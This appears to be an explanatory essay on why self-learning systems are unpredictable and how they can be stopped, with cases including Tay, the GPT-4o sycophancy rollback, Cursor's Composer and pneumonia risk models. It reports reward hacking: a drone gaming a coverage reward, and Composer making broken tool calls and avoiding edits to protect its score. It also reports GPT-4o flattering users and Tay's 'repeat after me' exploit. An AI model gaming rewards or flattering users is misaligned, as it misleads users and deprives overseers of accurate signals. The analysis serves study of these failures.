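# Unpredictable self-learning algorithms and mechanisms for stopping them

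## Why learning systems are hard to predict and what it means to stop one

A self-learning system is a computer system whose behaviour comes from patterns in data. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and prisons use them to estimate which inmates will reoffend. Chatbots and driverless cars work the same way. Developers choose the data, the goal and the training method, but training produces the rule the system follows. Developers often cannot predict what that rule will do with a new case, or explain afterwards why it did what it did. This leaves everyone else unsure whether to trust a decision, who is responsible for it, and when to halt the system.

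Engineers and lawmakers have proposed two main remedies. One is interpretability, the degree to which a person can see how a model turns inputs into outputs. The other is a termination mechanism, any technical or legal means of interrupting, suspending, rolling back, withdrawing or deleting the system. How much either can help depends on where the unpredictability comes from.

### Written rules, learned rules and rules that keep changing

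A programmer can build a spam filter by writing a rule by hand, such as one that blocks every message containing a certain phrase. Or the programmer can collect messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and run a training procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs match the marks. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers, use the trained filter as an example. The Act does not cover systems that run only on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

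Handwritten rules can also produce unexpected results. In *自动化行政中算法的法律控制*, a legal study of automated public administration, Wang Bin (王, 2023) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers turned traffic regulations into code. Their programs differed considerably, even when the programmers worked from the same text. In Colorado, a benefits system introduced in 2004 made thousands of wrong decisions, many of them because programmers had distorted the rules while coding them. Programmers can correct such an error once they find the faulty line of code. With a learning system, as Wang points out, the logic of the decisions comes mostly from the training data and leaves little trace in the source code. Someone reading the code can therefore see how the system learned, but can find out very little about what it learned.

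After training, a model may be locked or adaptive. A locked model gives the same output for the same input until someone releases a new version, apart from any randomness the designers add deliberately, as they do in most chatbots. An adaptive model keeps learning from new data while in use, continuously or at short intervals, so the same loan application might succeed on Monday and fail on Friday. The AI Act covers both kinds, because it defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and the European Commission reads "may" as making adaptiveness optional. The Commission's reading does not bind the courts, but the word is hard to read any other way.

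The Commission reserves the term "self-learning" for adaptive systems. A broader definition covering every system that learned its rule from data fits the problem better, because most causes of these systems' unpredictability also affect locked models.

### Where the unpredictability comes from

Usually many models fit the training data equally well, and training produces one of them more or less by accident. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the arbitrary choices made at the start of training. On the standard test, the copies had an average accuracy of 75.9%, with a spread of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the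 spread grew to 2.4 points. Two copies picked at random disagreed on about 25% of ordinary test pictures, and on 51% of pictures that showed the same classes of object in unfamiliar settings. The team found the same problem in ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease. Two of them gave nearly identical risk estimates for every camera type in the training data, but visibly different ones for a camera type absent from that data.

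Equally accurate models can disagree even without a new camera. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 medical imaging models in batches of 50, again varying only the random starting values. In the main experiment, all but two models were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their batch. Yet the starting values led models in the same batch to give conflicting answers on between 1.2% of cases (in one set of blood cell images) and 50% (in one set of breast ultrasounds).

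The problem is smaller than the upper figure suggests, at least in some settings. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 similarly accurate models for RisCanvi, a tool that has helped prison staff in Catalonia assess the risk of reoffending since 2009. The models weighted the facts about an inmate quite differently, but all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of inmates, and two models picked at random agreed 91% of the time. Most disagreements involved people close to the line between low and high risk. Singh and Castillo suspect that agreement was higher because they required every model to lower the risk score when an inmate made progress in rehabilitation and to keep error rates similar across groups. The share of cases decided by chance therefore varies widely from task to task, and developers can measure it before release.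 Locked models are fully affected, because the chance differences arise during training.

Learning systems are also hard to predict because training optimises whatever the designers measured, which may differ from what they wanted. For example, health systems in the United States have used a commercial tool to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted future medical spending as a stand-in for medical need. It may have predicted spending accurately, but *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts Obermeyer and colleagues' finding that Black patients were less likely to get a place than equally sick white patients, because unequal access to care had kept spending on Black patients lower.

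The gap can be stranger in reinforcement learning, where a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes a drone that is rewarded for coverage and earns the reward by hovering near users while its battery drains to a dangerous level. The book uses a formal definition of this weakness from Skalse and colleagues, in which a reward is hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. Most practical rewards are hackable to some degree. Locking the model does not help, because the model already contains the fault. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studies finished models that exploit flaws in how a user has specified a task, and it lists sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, among the well-documented forms of this behaviour.

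A model with the right goal can still fail under distribution shift, when the cases it receives no longer resemble its training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a program for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks, which surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors already thought cancerous. In real use, the program would be used before a doctor had judged the lesion, so there would be no ink. They distinguish this failure from the one in their own experiments. If the training data are misleading, identically trained copies should all go wrong in the same way, but if the data are consistent with several solutions, the copies should behave differently from one another. Developers who train more than one copy therefore have an easy way to tell the two failures apart.

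Locked models do worst when conditions change, because they stay fixed after training. RisCanvi often lacks up-to-date training data, according to Singh and Castillo, because someone must first determine under complicated legal rules whether each released prisoner reoffended within five years, and the institution lacks the resources to do this regularly. An adaptive model can follow changes more closely, but it is exposed to feedback loops, in which a system's own decisions shape the data it later learns from. For example, some risk tools treat a new arrest as proof of reoffending. Arrest rates differ between groups for reasons other than crime, and a tool that trains on arrests can reinforce the difference.

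Mathematicians have worked out when such a loop settles down. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, start from a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues about a model that its owner retrains again and again on the population it has just influenced. Let ε measure how strongly the population's data change when the model changes, β how sharply the training signal responds to a change in the data, and γ how steeply the loss (the penalty for error that training minimises) curves around its best point. If

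εβ/γ < 1,

each round of retraining shrinks the remaining distance to a stable model by at least that factor, and the process converges. When people react strongly to the model, ε is large and the guarantee disappears. A locked model cannot close such a loop unaided. It still alters the data, though, and the loop closes when someone trains the next version on them.

People may also deliberately manipulate the system. Valdrighi and colleagues mention loan applicants who change the details their score depends on without becoming more likely to repay. Users can fool a locked model this way, and a trick that works once will work for everyone until a new version comes out, though an investigator can reproduce it just as reliably. Only an adaptive model can also learn from what these users do. Albert and Brown (2024) warn in *Beyond the Iudex Threshold* that if a model learns directly from outsiders'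 prompts, its creator may lose control of both its outputs and its development.

Last, systems can become hard to predict when they interact. Suppose one online seller's program always sets a price 1% below its rival's, and the rival's program always sets a price 30% above the first seller's. Both rules are simple, but together they multiply the price by about 1.29 each round, which makes it more than twelve times as high after ten rounds. Neither program learns, so locked models can have this problem too. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) focuses mainly on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks through tools and online services with little human involvement. Their activity is spread across models, cloud services, users and other software, so stopping it at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

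### A lender that learns only from its own loans

A small example shows how luck and feedback combine. A lender's program estimates a group's repayment rate as the share of past borrowers from the group who repaid, and it approves applicants from the group only if that estimate is at least 70%. The true rate is 80%, so the right policy is to lend. The program makes ten loans to the group before it starts applying the rule.

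On average eight of the ten borrowers will repay. But if borrowers repay independently of one another, the chance that six or fewer do is

P(X ≤ 6) = Σₖ₌₀⁶ C(10,k) · 0.8ᵏ · 0.2¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.12.

In that case the estimate is 60% or lower and the lender stops lending to the group. Without new loans there are no new repayments, so the estimate never changes. Out of a hundred lenders with identical code and applicants, about twelve would permanently exclude the group after ten loans, and the rest would keep lending. A lender with seven repayments out of ten would also stop if the eleventh borrower defaulted, because its estimate would fall to 7 in 11, or 64%. Counting that eleventh loan raises the share of lenders that exclude the group to about 16%.

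If the program instead overestimates the repayment rate, further lending corrects the error. Suppose the true rate is 60%, so the lender should refuse. There is about a 38% chance that seven or more of the first ten borrowers repay anyway, and the program keeps lending. More borrowers then default, and the estimate eventually falls below 70%. A program that underestimates the rate and stops lending gets no new data to correct its estimate.

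Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. According to *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), repayment or default is observable "only if the loan is made". Similarly, a court learns whether defendants reoffend only if it releases them. Collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Valdrighi and colleagues prove this with an example in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of one type and the rest are of another. If the model begins with any preference for the rarer type, however slight, it accepts only that type and sees only repaid loans, and retraining pushes the preference to the highest value the model allows. The missing outcomes alone cause this, since applicants in the example do not react to the model. If the lender had known every applicant's outcome, training would have removed the preference.

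The proposed remedy is to keep rejected applicants in the calculation. For each one, the lender assumes a range of possible repayment rates and trains the model against the worst case in that range. This limits how far the model can be from the one that complete data would have produced. In simulated lending, the results came close to those of training with every outcome known. The method requires someone to supply a believable range, and a range as wide as 0 to 100% gives only a weak guarantee.

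A more direct cure is to explore by approving a few applicants whom the rule would refuse. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) applies this idea to job applications and compares an algorithm that explores with a conventional one and with the firm's existing practice. The comparison has the same problem, since the firm's records show how good a candidate was only if somebody interviewed that person. In the lending example, even occasional loans to the excluded group would in time bring the estimate back towards 80%. The lender must pay for this exploration without knowing whether the group's poor results so far were just bad luck.

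### Three dilemmas

People who have to act on such a system's output may be unable to justify doing so. Wang notes that an official decision is justified by showing that a fact caused an outcome and that the decision is therefore right, which learned models usually cannot support. It is also unclear whose will the decision expresses. Predictive multiplicity, where equally accurate models give different predictions, makes this worse. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) borrows the phrase "crisis of justifiability" for the situation of a person who is refused a loan by one model when an equally accurate model would have approved it. Even a full explanation of the first model would not tell that person why the lender used it instead of the other. Interpretable models and after-the-fact explanations therefore solve only part of the problem.

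Wang answers the demand for reasons by comparing algorithms to medicines. Patients sensibly take medicines whose workings they do not understand, because licensing, professional standards and reliable data give them grounds to trust the doctor. Public trust in an algorithm could rest on similar institutions. The analogy supports trust in a system that has not changed since regulators examined it, so it fits a locked model much better than an adaptive one.

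Responsibility is the second difficulty. Albert and Brown argue that tort and criminal law rely on intent and causation, and that neither fits a machine judgement that its creators did not intend. Tight constraints on the machine forfeit the benefit of learning, but loose ones allow unanticipated harm. They would prohibit certain high-risk judgements, regulate the others according to risk, and require human oversight. But they seem too quick to treat unforeseen harm as unforeseeable. Nobody could have said which of the hundred lenders would shut the group out, but anyone could have calculated that about twelve would. Developers can likewise use the stress tests of D'Amour and colleagues to discover, before release, that a model's behaviour on new cases depends on chance. A developer who cannot predict an individual result can often predict the odds, and it is reasonable to hold the developer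 responsible for doing so.

The third choice is between the harm of letting a system run and the harm of stopping it. Perez illustrates both with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. The button worked, and anyone was free to press it. But pressing it without cause can also injure people, since a sudden halt may throw riders off balance. An abrupt shutdown at a chemical plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and one halted train on a railway holds up others.

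The harm from stopping a predictive model is less visible, and it falls on the people who would have gained from the model's correct decisions. Singh and Castillo measure a small-scale tradeoff of this kind in their proposal to give each inmate the lowest score that any of the equally good models produces. Compared with ordinary models built for accuracy alone, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to about 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders the tool missed from 17% to 31%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a needless year in prison against a new crime, which modelling cannot settle.

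### Kinds of stop, and five questions

"Stopping" covers several different acts, and they leave different things behind.

| Termination mechanism | What happens | In the lending example |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | Someone halts the system while it is running | The program stops partway through a day's applications |
| Suspension | The system goes out of use for a time, with conditions for its return | Loan officers decide until an audit is complete |
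| Rollback | An earlier version replaces the current one | The lender restores last month's estimates |
| Withdrawal | The provider or user takes the system out of service with no set date for its return | The lender gives up automated approval |
| Deletion | The owner erases the model, and sometimes the data behind it | Nobody can run the program again, or inspect it |

Operators can also switch off an adaptive model's learning while it keeps making decisions. This turns it into a locked model, which retains whatever it has already learned, good or bad. Rolling back to an earlier version undoes bad learning, but only if someone saved that version and the conditions that spoiled the current one have changed. If the lender rolled back to the day before its first loan, it would start again with ten new borrowers and face the same 12% risk.

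Stops can also be partial. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke an AI agent's identity and authorisations altogether, from soft stops, which take away its permissions or tools. The smallest stop applies to a single case. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models side by side and withholding the automatic answer when they disagree, so that a human expert decides. This catches cases where the answer depends on the choice of model, but it misses those where all the models agree on a wrong answer, some of which also appeared in their experiments.

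A switch is only one part of a stop. Perez analyses stopping as an institutional practice and asks what it is possible to interrupt, who has the authority, what evidence suffices, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. With the last two points merged, and two more added for what comes afterwards, this gives five questions to put to any case:

1. What can people stop: one output, one function or the whole system, and how quickly?
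2. Who has the stopping authority, meaning the legal or organisational power to order a stop?
3. What is the trigger, the evidence or event that justifies a stop, and who is in a position to notice it?
4. What takes over? This asks both for a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm, and for a fallback, the person, rule or older system that makes the decisions in the meantime.
5. When may the system restart, and on what evidence?

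The lender does badly on the third question and worse on the fifth. Its managers can switch the program off, but they have nothing in their records to show that they should. The estimate for the group is still 60%, the program is following its rule, and the applicants it turned away cannot show that they would have repaid. The evidence would have to come from outside those records, perhaps from another lender's, or from lending to the group again. If the managers switch the program off and the loan officers who take over rely on the same 60%, they will keep refusing the group, and the suspension will produce no better evidence.

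## Two chatbots pulled back after learning from users

Companies with public chatbots learn of a fault much sooner than the lender would, because users post the worst replies online. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline in March 2016 after about 16 hours. In April 2025, OpenAI began returning ChatGPT to an earlier version three days after finishing an update. Both companies wanted their programs to improve through contact with users, but only OpenAI had an earlier version to restore.

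### Tay

Tay imitated the speech of a 19-year-old American woman. Microsoft released it on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016, mainly for people aged 18 to 24. According to a launch-day report by Fortune (2016), the company had trained Tay on anonymised public data, and Tay would record its conversations to tailor its speech to each person. Walker (2016) quotes a developer who expected Tay to get "smarter" the more people talked to it. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, since its similar chatbot Xiaoice was already talking to 15 million people in China.

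Two days after the launch, Microsoft explained what had happened in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), a statement by its head of research, Peter Lee. Lee wrote that the team had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay, and had expected to learn more once the public joined in. He said "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had then exploited a vulnerability. Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing this, but did not say what the vulnerability was.

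In a post that week on the blog Exploring Possibility Space, Russell Thomas (2016) tried to work out what had happened. Users of /pol/, a message board on the website 4chan where people enjoy provoking outsiders, began baiting Tay at about 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours they tried things more or less at random, with little lasting effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on the board.

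Repeating text on command requires no learning. Thomas guessed that a programmer had hand-coded the command early in development and nobody had removed it before release. Tay certainly had other handwritten rules, including a stock reply about Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. If Thomas is right, many of the worst tweets came from a programming oversight that checking the code could have caught.

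The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reported, based on a search of Tay's more than 96,000 tweets, that many of the nastiest merely copied users. But Tay also wrote some offensive tweets without being told to repeat them. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Within 15 hours it also called feminism a "cult" and declared "i love feminism now".

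It is still unclear whether Tay picked up such things from its users. Thomas first wrote that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's vocabulary and come back in later conversations, but he withdrew the claim the same day after finding no example. He had no access to the code, so his failure to find one proves little. According to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces an entry from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the repeated abuse did skew Tay's data, and Tay later produced it unprompted in front of innocent users. The Gervais reply does not settle the matter, because Thomas read it as a clumsy recombination of material from a large body of text, and that material could have come from the original training data. One way to find out would be to put the same question to a copy of Tay saved before the launch. Without such a comparison, the popular story that Twitter taught a chatbot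 racism in a day is unproven, and it is probably wrong about the copied tweets.

Microsoft took Tay offline shortly after midnight and deleted many of the tweets that morning. It first told reporters that it was "making some adjustments". It later blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement quoted in Spokane Public Radio's *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet* (2016). Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, point out that nobody outside the company knows how closely staff were watching, or whether they acted because of the tweets or the public's complaints about them.

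They argue that people should have monitored Tay for at least its first 24 hours, and that the public would then have seen none of the offensive output. That would be true only if someone had read each tweet before it went out. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or about 100 a minute. If checking one took five seconds, nine people reading without a break could have kept up. The replies would have been slower, but Microsoft could easily have afforded the staff.

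Lee wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay came back a week after the launch, and Microsoft said it had activated the chatbot by accident during testing. The Independent's *TayTweets* describes Tay repeatedly posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" and then a message about smoking cannabis in front of the police, before Microsoft made the account private. Microsoft never deliberately released Tay again, and in December 2016 it released a different chatbot, Zo.

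Lee's condition would have been hard to meet. Miller and colleagues argue that software which learns from the public always has weaknesses of this kind, so its developers should expect behaviour they did not anticipate. Microsoft could test Tay only against the attacks it knew about, so testing could not show that the company had anticipated every attack.

### The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

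ChatGPT learned from its users more slowly. The model behind it in early 2025, GPT-4o, changed only when OpenAI released an update, and the company had issued five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company makes these updates. Developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The developers decide how much each signal counts.

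In its 25 April update to ChatGPT, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen when nobody touches the primary signal itself. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user ratings, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer wins:

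0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72, against 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66.

Suppose the developers then make a second change that favours flattery just as strongly and also takes a 20% share. The primary signal's share drops to 60%, and the flattering answer outscores the candid one by 0.72 to 0.64. Either change alone would have left the candid answer ahead. This matches OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The other changes involved fresher data and memory, which is what ChatGPT retains about a user. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

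A rating also records only what a user thinks of one answer at the time. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls a bad plan brilliant and regret it a month later, when the rating is already in the training data. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which worried OpenAI because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

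### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a new model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new model while the rest kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it. The Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the trial included several candidate versions. Four employees told the New York Times that users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

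The A/B test counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and these ratings were now also part of the reward used in training. The test therefore partly measured whether the model had learned what it was trained to do. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on such a test, however many users took part.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, in what it calls "vibe checks". OpenAI says some of these testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The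 two accounts conflict over whether anyone identified sycophancy before the release. Either way, the decision-makers had a warning from expert staff and good numbers from users, and they relied on the numbers. OpenAI has since called this "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched the early data over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation, which reduced the harm without replacing the model. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

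### What a rollback needs

OpenAI could go back because it had kept an earlier version that people had already been using. That version only had to be better than the one it replaced. According to The Decoder, the restored March model had problems with sycophancy too.

Microsoft had no such option, because Tay had been on Twitter for less than a day and had no older public version. A copy saved before the launch would have been free of anything users had taught it, but it would still have contained the repeat command, which thousands of people now knew how to use. Deleting the command would have stopped the copying, but not replies like the one about Gervais if they came from the original data. Taking Tay offline was an adequate safe state because nobody depended on the experiment, whereas switching ChatGPT off would have disrupted its users far more.

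A stored version is of little use until someone notices the fault in the new one. Releasing the new version in stages helps because most users stay on the old one while developers compare the two groups. If the new version fails, fewer people have to be moved back. OpenAI released its update to a small group first, but learned mainly that those users liked it. Developers need a measure that can get worse while users are still pleased. They could ask the model each factual question twice, stating opposite opinions, and count how often its answer changes to match. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

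Someone must also have the power to act on the evidence. Perez asks whose knowledge counts, and at OpenAI in April 2025, users' ratings outweighed testers' judgement. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems based on such judgement, even when the A/B test results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early and comment on them. The commitment matters more than the extra testing, because the April testers had already given a warning but lacked the power to delay the release.

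Even a quick rollback cannot withdraw advice that people have already followed, and the ratings users gave the faulty version stay in the company's records. If developers train the next model on those ratings without a correction, they may bring back the fault they just removed.

### A model retrained every five hours

Some companies now update their models from live use much faster than OpenAI did in 2025. Cursor makes a program for writing software, and its model Composer writes and edits the code. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' behaviour and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

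Each round begins with billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, and runs a set of tests on it, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the method raised the share of edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28%, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%, and made responses 10.3% faster.

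Cursor keeps the interval short because training works best on data from the model being trained. Training on data from an older version is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Cursor cannot simply add a week of testing to each round, because the longer a version waits for approval, the less closely it matches the data for training the next one.

Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases in which training exploited a flaw in the reward. Composer uses tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded every example in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. Training therefore penalised failed attempts with valid calls but not broken calls, and Composer began to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The second flaw, which was harder to see, was that part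 of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so a risky edit could lower its score but a clarifying question could not. Composer asked more questions and edited less, and without a correction the rate of editing would have collapsed. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks more likely but also easier to catch, because real users want their work done and will complain. Each exploit then becomes a kind of bug report. This argument is more convincing for code than for conversation, since a programmer usually finds out soon whether the code works. It also depends, as they acknowledge, on a reward that truly captures what users want. Without one, users may reward the exploit themselves, as people in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update did by giving it a thumbs-up.

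Frequent releases also give a developer many versions to return to, but make it harder to choose one. OpenAI took about two days after its release to conclude that the model was at fault. At one release every five hours, Cursor could put out nine more versions in that time, each trained on data from the one before. Staff would have to find the last sound version and discard the training data collected since. Tests before release may not help much if each version only has to do about as well as its predecessor. A loss of half a percent per release could easily go unnoticed, but would add up to about 15% after a week. To catch such a decline, developers need to keep an older version fixed and compare every new one with it.

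## Two hospital models: a hidden rule and a change of patients

A hospital finds out much later than a programmer whether a model's output was right, and by then its doctors have treated the patient, which changes the outcome. This difficulty affected two models from American hospitals. In the 1990s, researchers rejected a neural network for pneumonia patients before it was used in anyone's care, because of a rule they had found in a different model. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off an alert for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when the coronavirus changed its mix of patients.

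### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a large project that tested whether machine learning could help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would estimate each patient's probability of dying. Hospitals would then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for them because hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weakened immune system.

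The most accurate candidates were neural networks, which pass a patient's details through layers of weighted sums that nobody can follow by eye. The researchers compared models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of patients, the network scored 0.86. Logistic regression, a traditional method that gives each fact about a patient one fixed weight, scored 0.77.

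The project also tried a system that learned explicit rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without hospital care, they would have been in much greater danger than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have treated asthmatics as low-risk and withheld the care that kept their death rate low.

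The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by retraining without asthmatics or by removing asthma from the inputs. But they had found the asthma rule only because it happened to be visible in another model, and they had no way to list what else the networks had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women more aggressively, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single number that anyone could change from negative to positive.

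A model with a lower AUC ranks more patients wrongly, so this caution sacrificed some accuracy, though probably less than the figures suggest. The researchers tested every model on patients whom doctors had already treated in the usual way, and for those patients the asthma rule counts as a correct prediction. Some unknown part of the network's lead may have come from patterns like this, which would have failed once hospitals began to act on them.

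### A model that doctors can read and edit

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a method that is still readable but more accurate than logistic regression. The data cover 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. The team trained the model on 9,847 of them and tested it on the other 4,352, using 46 facts about each patient, from age and heart rate to blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The model has the form

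g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

Here E[y] is the predicted probability p that the patient dies, and g converts it into log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which separate contributions can be added. The constant b sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that gives the points for one fact, such as age, and each fⱼₖ is a map of the points for a pair of facts, such as age and cancer. Training fits the single curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. The final model kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

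The team compared this model with four others on the pneumonia task and on predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. Two of the others, random forests and LogitBoost, combine many decision trees and are hard to interpret.

| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Curves and pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Single curves only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
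| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Random forests | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |

The comparison leaves out the old neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia patients. That margin puts it roughly level with the curves and pairs.

A doctor reads the model one curve at a time. The age curve is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, reaches zero at about 70, and climbs to +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86. Someone who is average in every other way starts from a baseline of about −2.2, which means a risk of 10%. At 86 the total is −1.85, so

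p = 1/(1 + e¹·⁸⁵) ≈ 14%.

At 45 the total is −2.47, which corresponds to a probability of about 8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which raises the 86-year-old's probability to about 30%.

The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute, which led the team to check the data. They found no patient with a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered such rates normal and entered zero, which appears in 91% of the records. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement may have changed people's insurance and habits in their mid-sixties, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, though the later jump could also be an accident of the data.

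The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who sees this can delete the term or redraw it. As an invented example, if asthma subtracts 0.3 points, an otherwise average asthmatic has a predicted risk of 7.6%. Deleting the term returns the prediction to 10%, and changing it to +0.3 raises it to 13%. Deletion does not distort the average prediction, because the method centres every curve on zero across the training patients.

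The data cannot supply the right value, though, because they include few asthmatics whom hospitals sent home, just as the lender's records contain no repayments from people it refused. The doctor has to set the number using medical knowledge. Whether the original term needs changing depends on how the model is used. In the slides of a talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who need to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get. The model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

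Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and they suspected the same cause. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, the 1990s network had probably learned such patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew, because the rule-based system had learned no rules about them. This supports the decision to reject the network. But the logistic regression that the researchers preferred may have contained the same faults, and they did not notice them even though they would have been visible in the model.

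A readable model helps only if somebody reads it, and larger models are harder to read. The readmission model has 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues sort the terms for each patient by how much they add to that person's risk, and look at the top ones. One patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission had already stayed in the hospital 40 times, including 19 times in the past year.

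### Explanations computed afterwards

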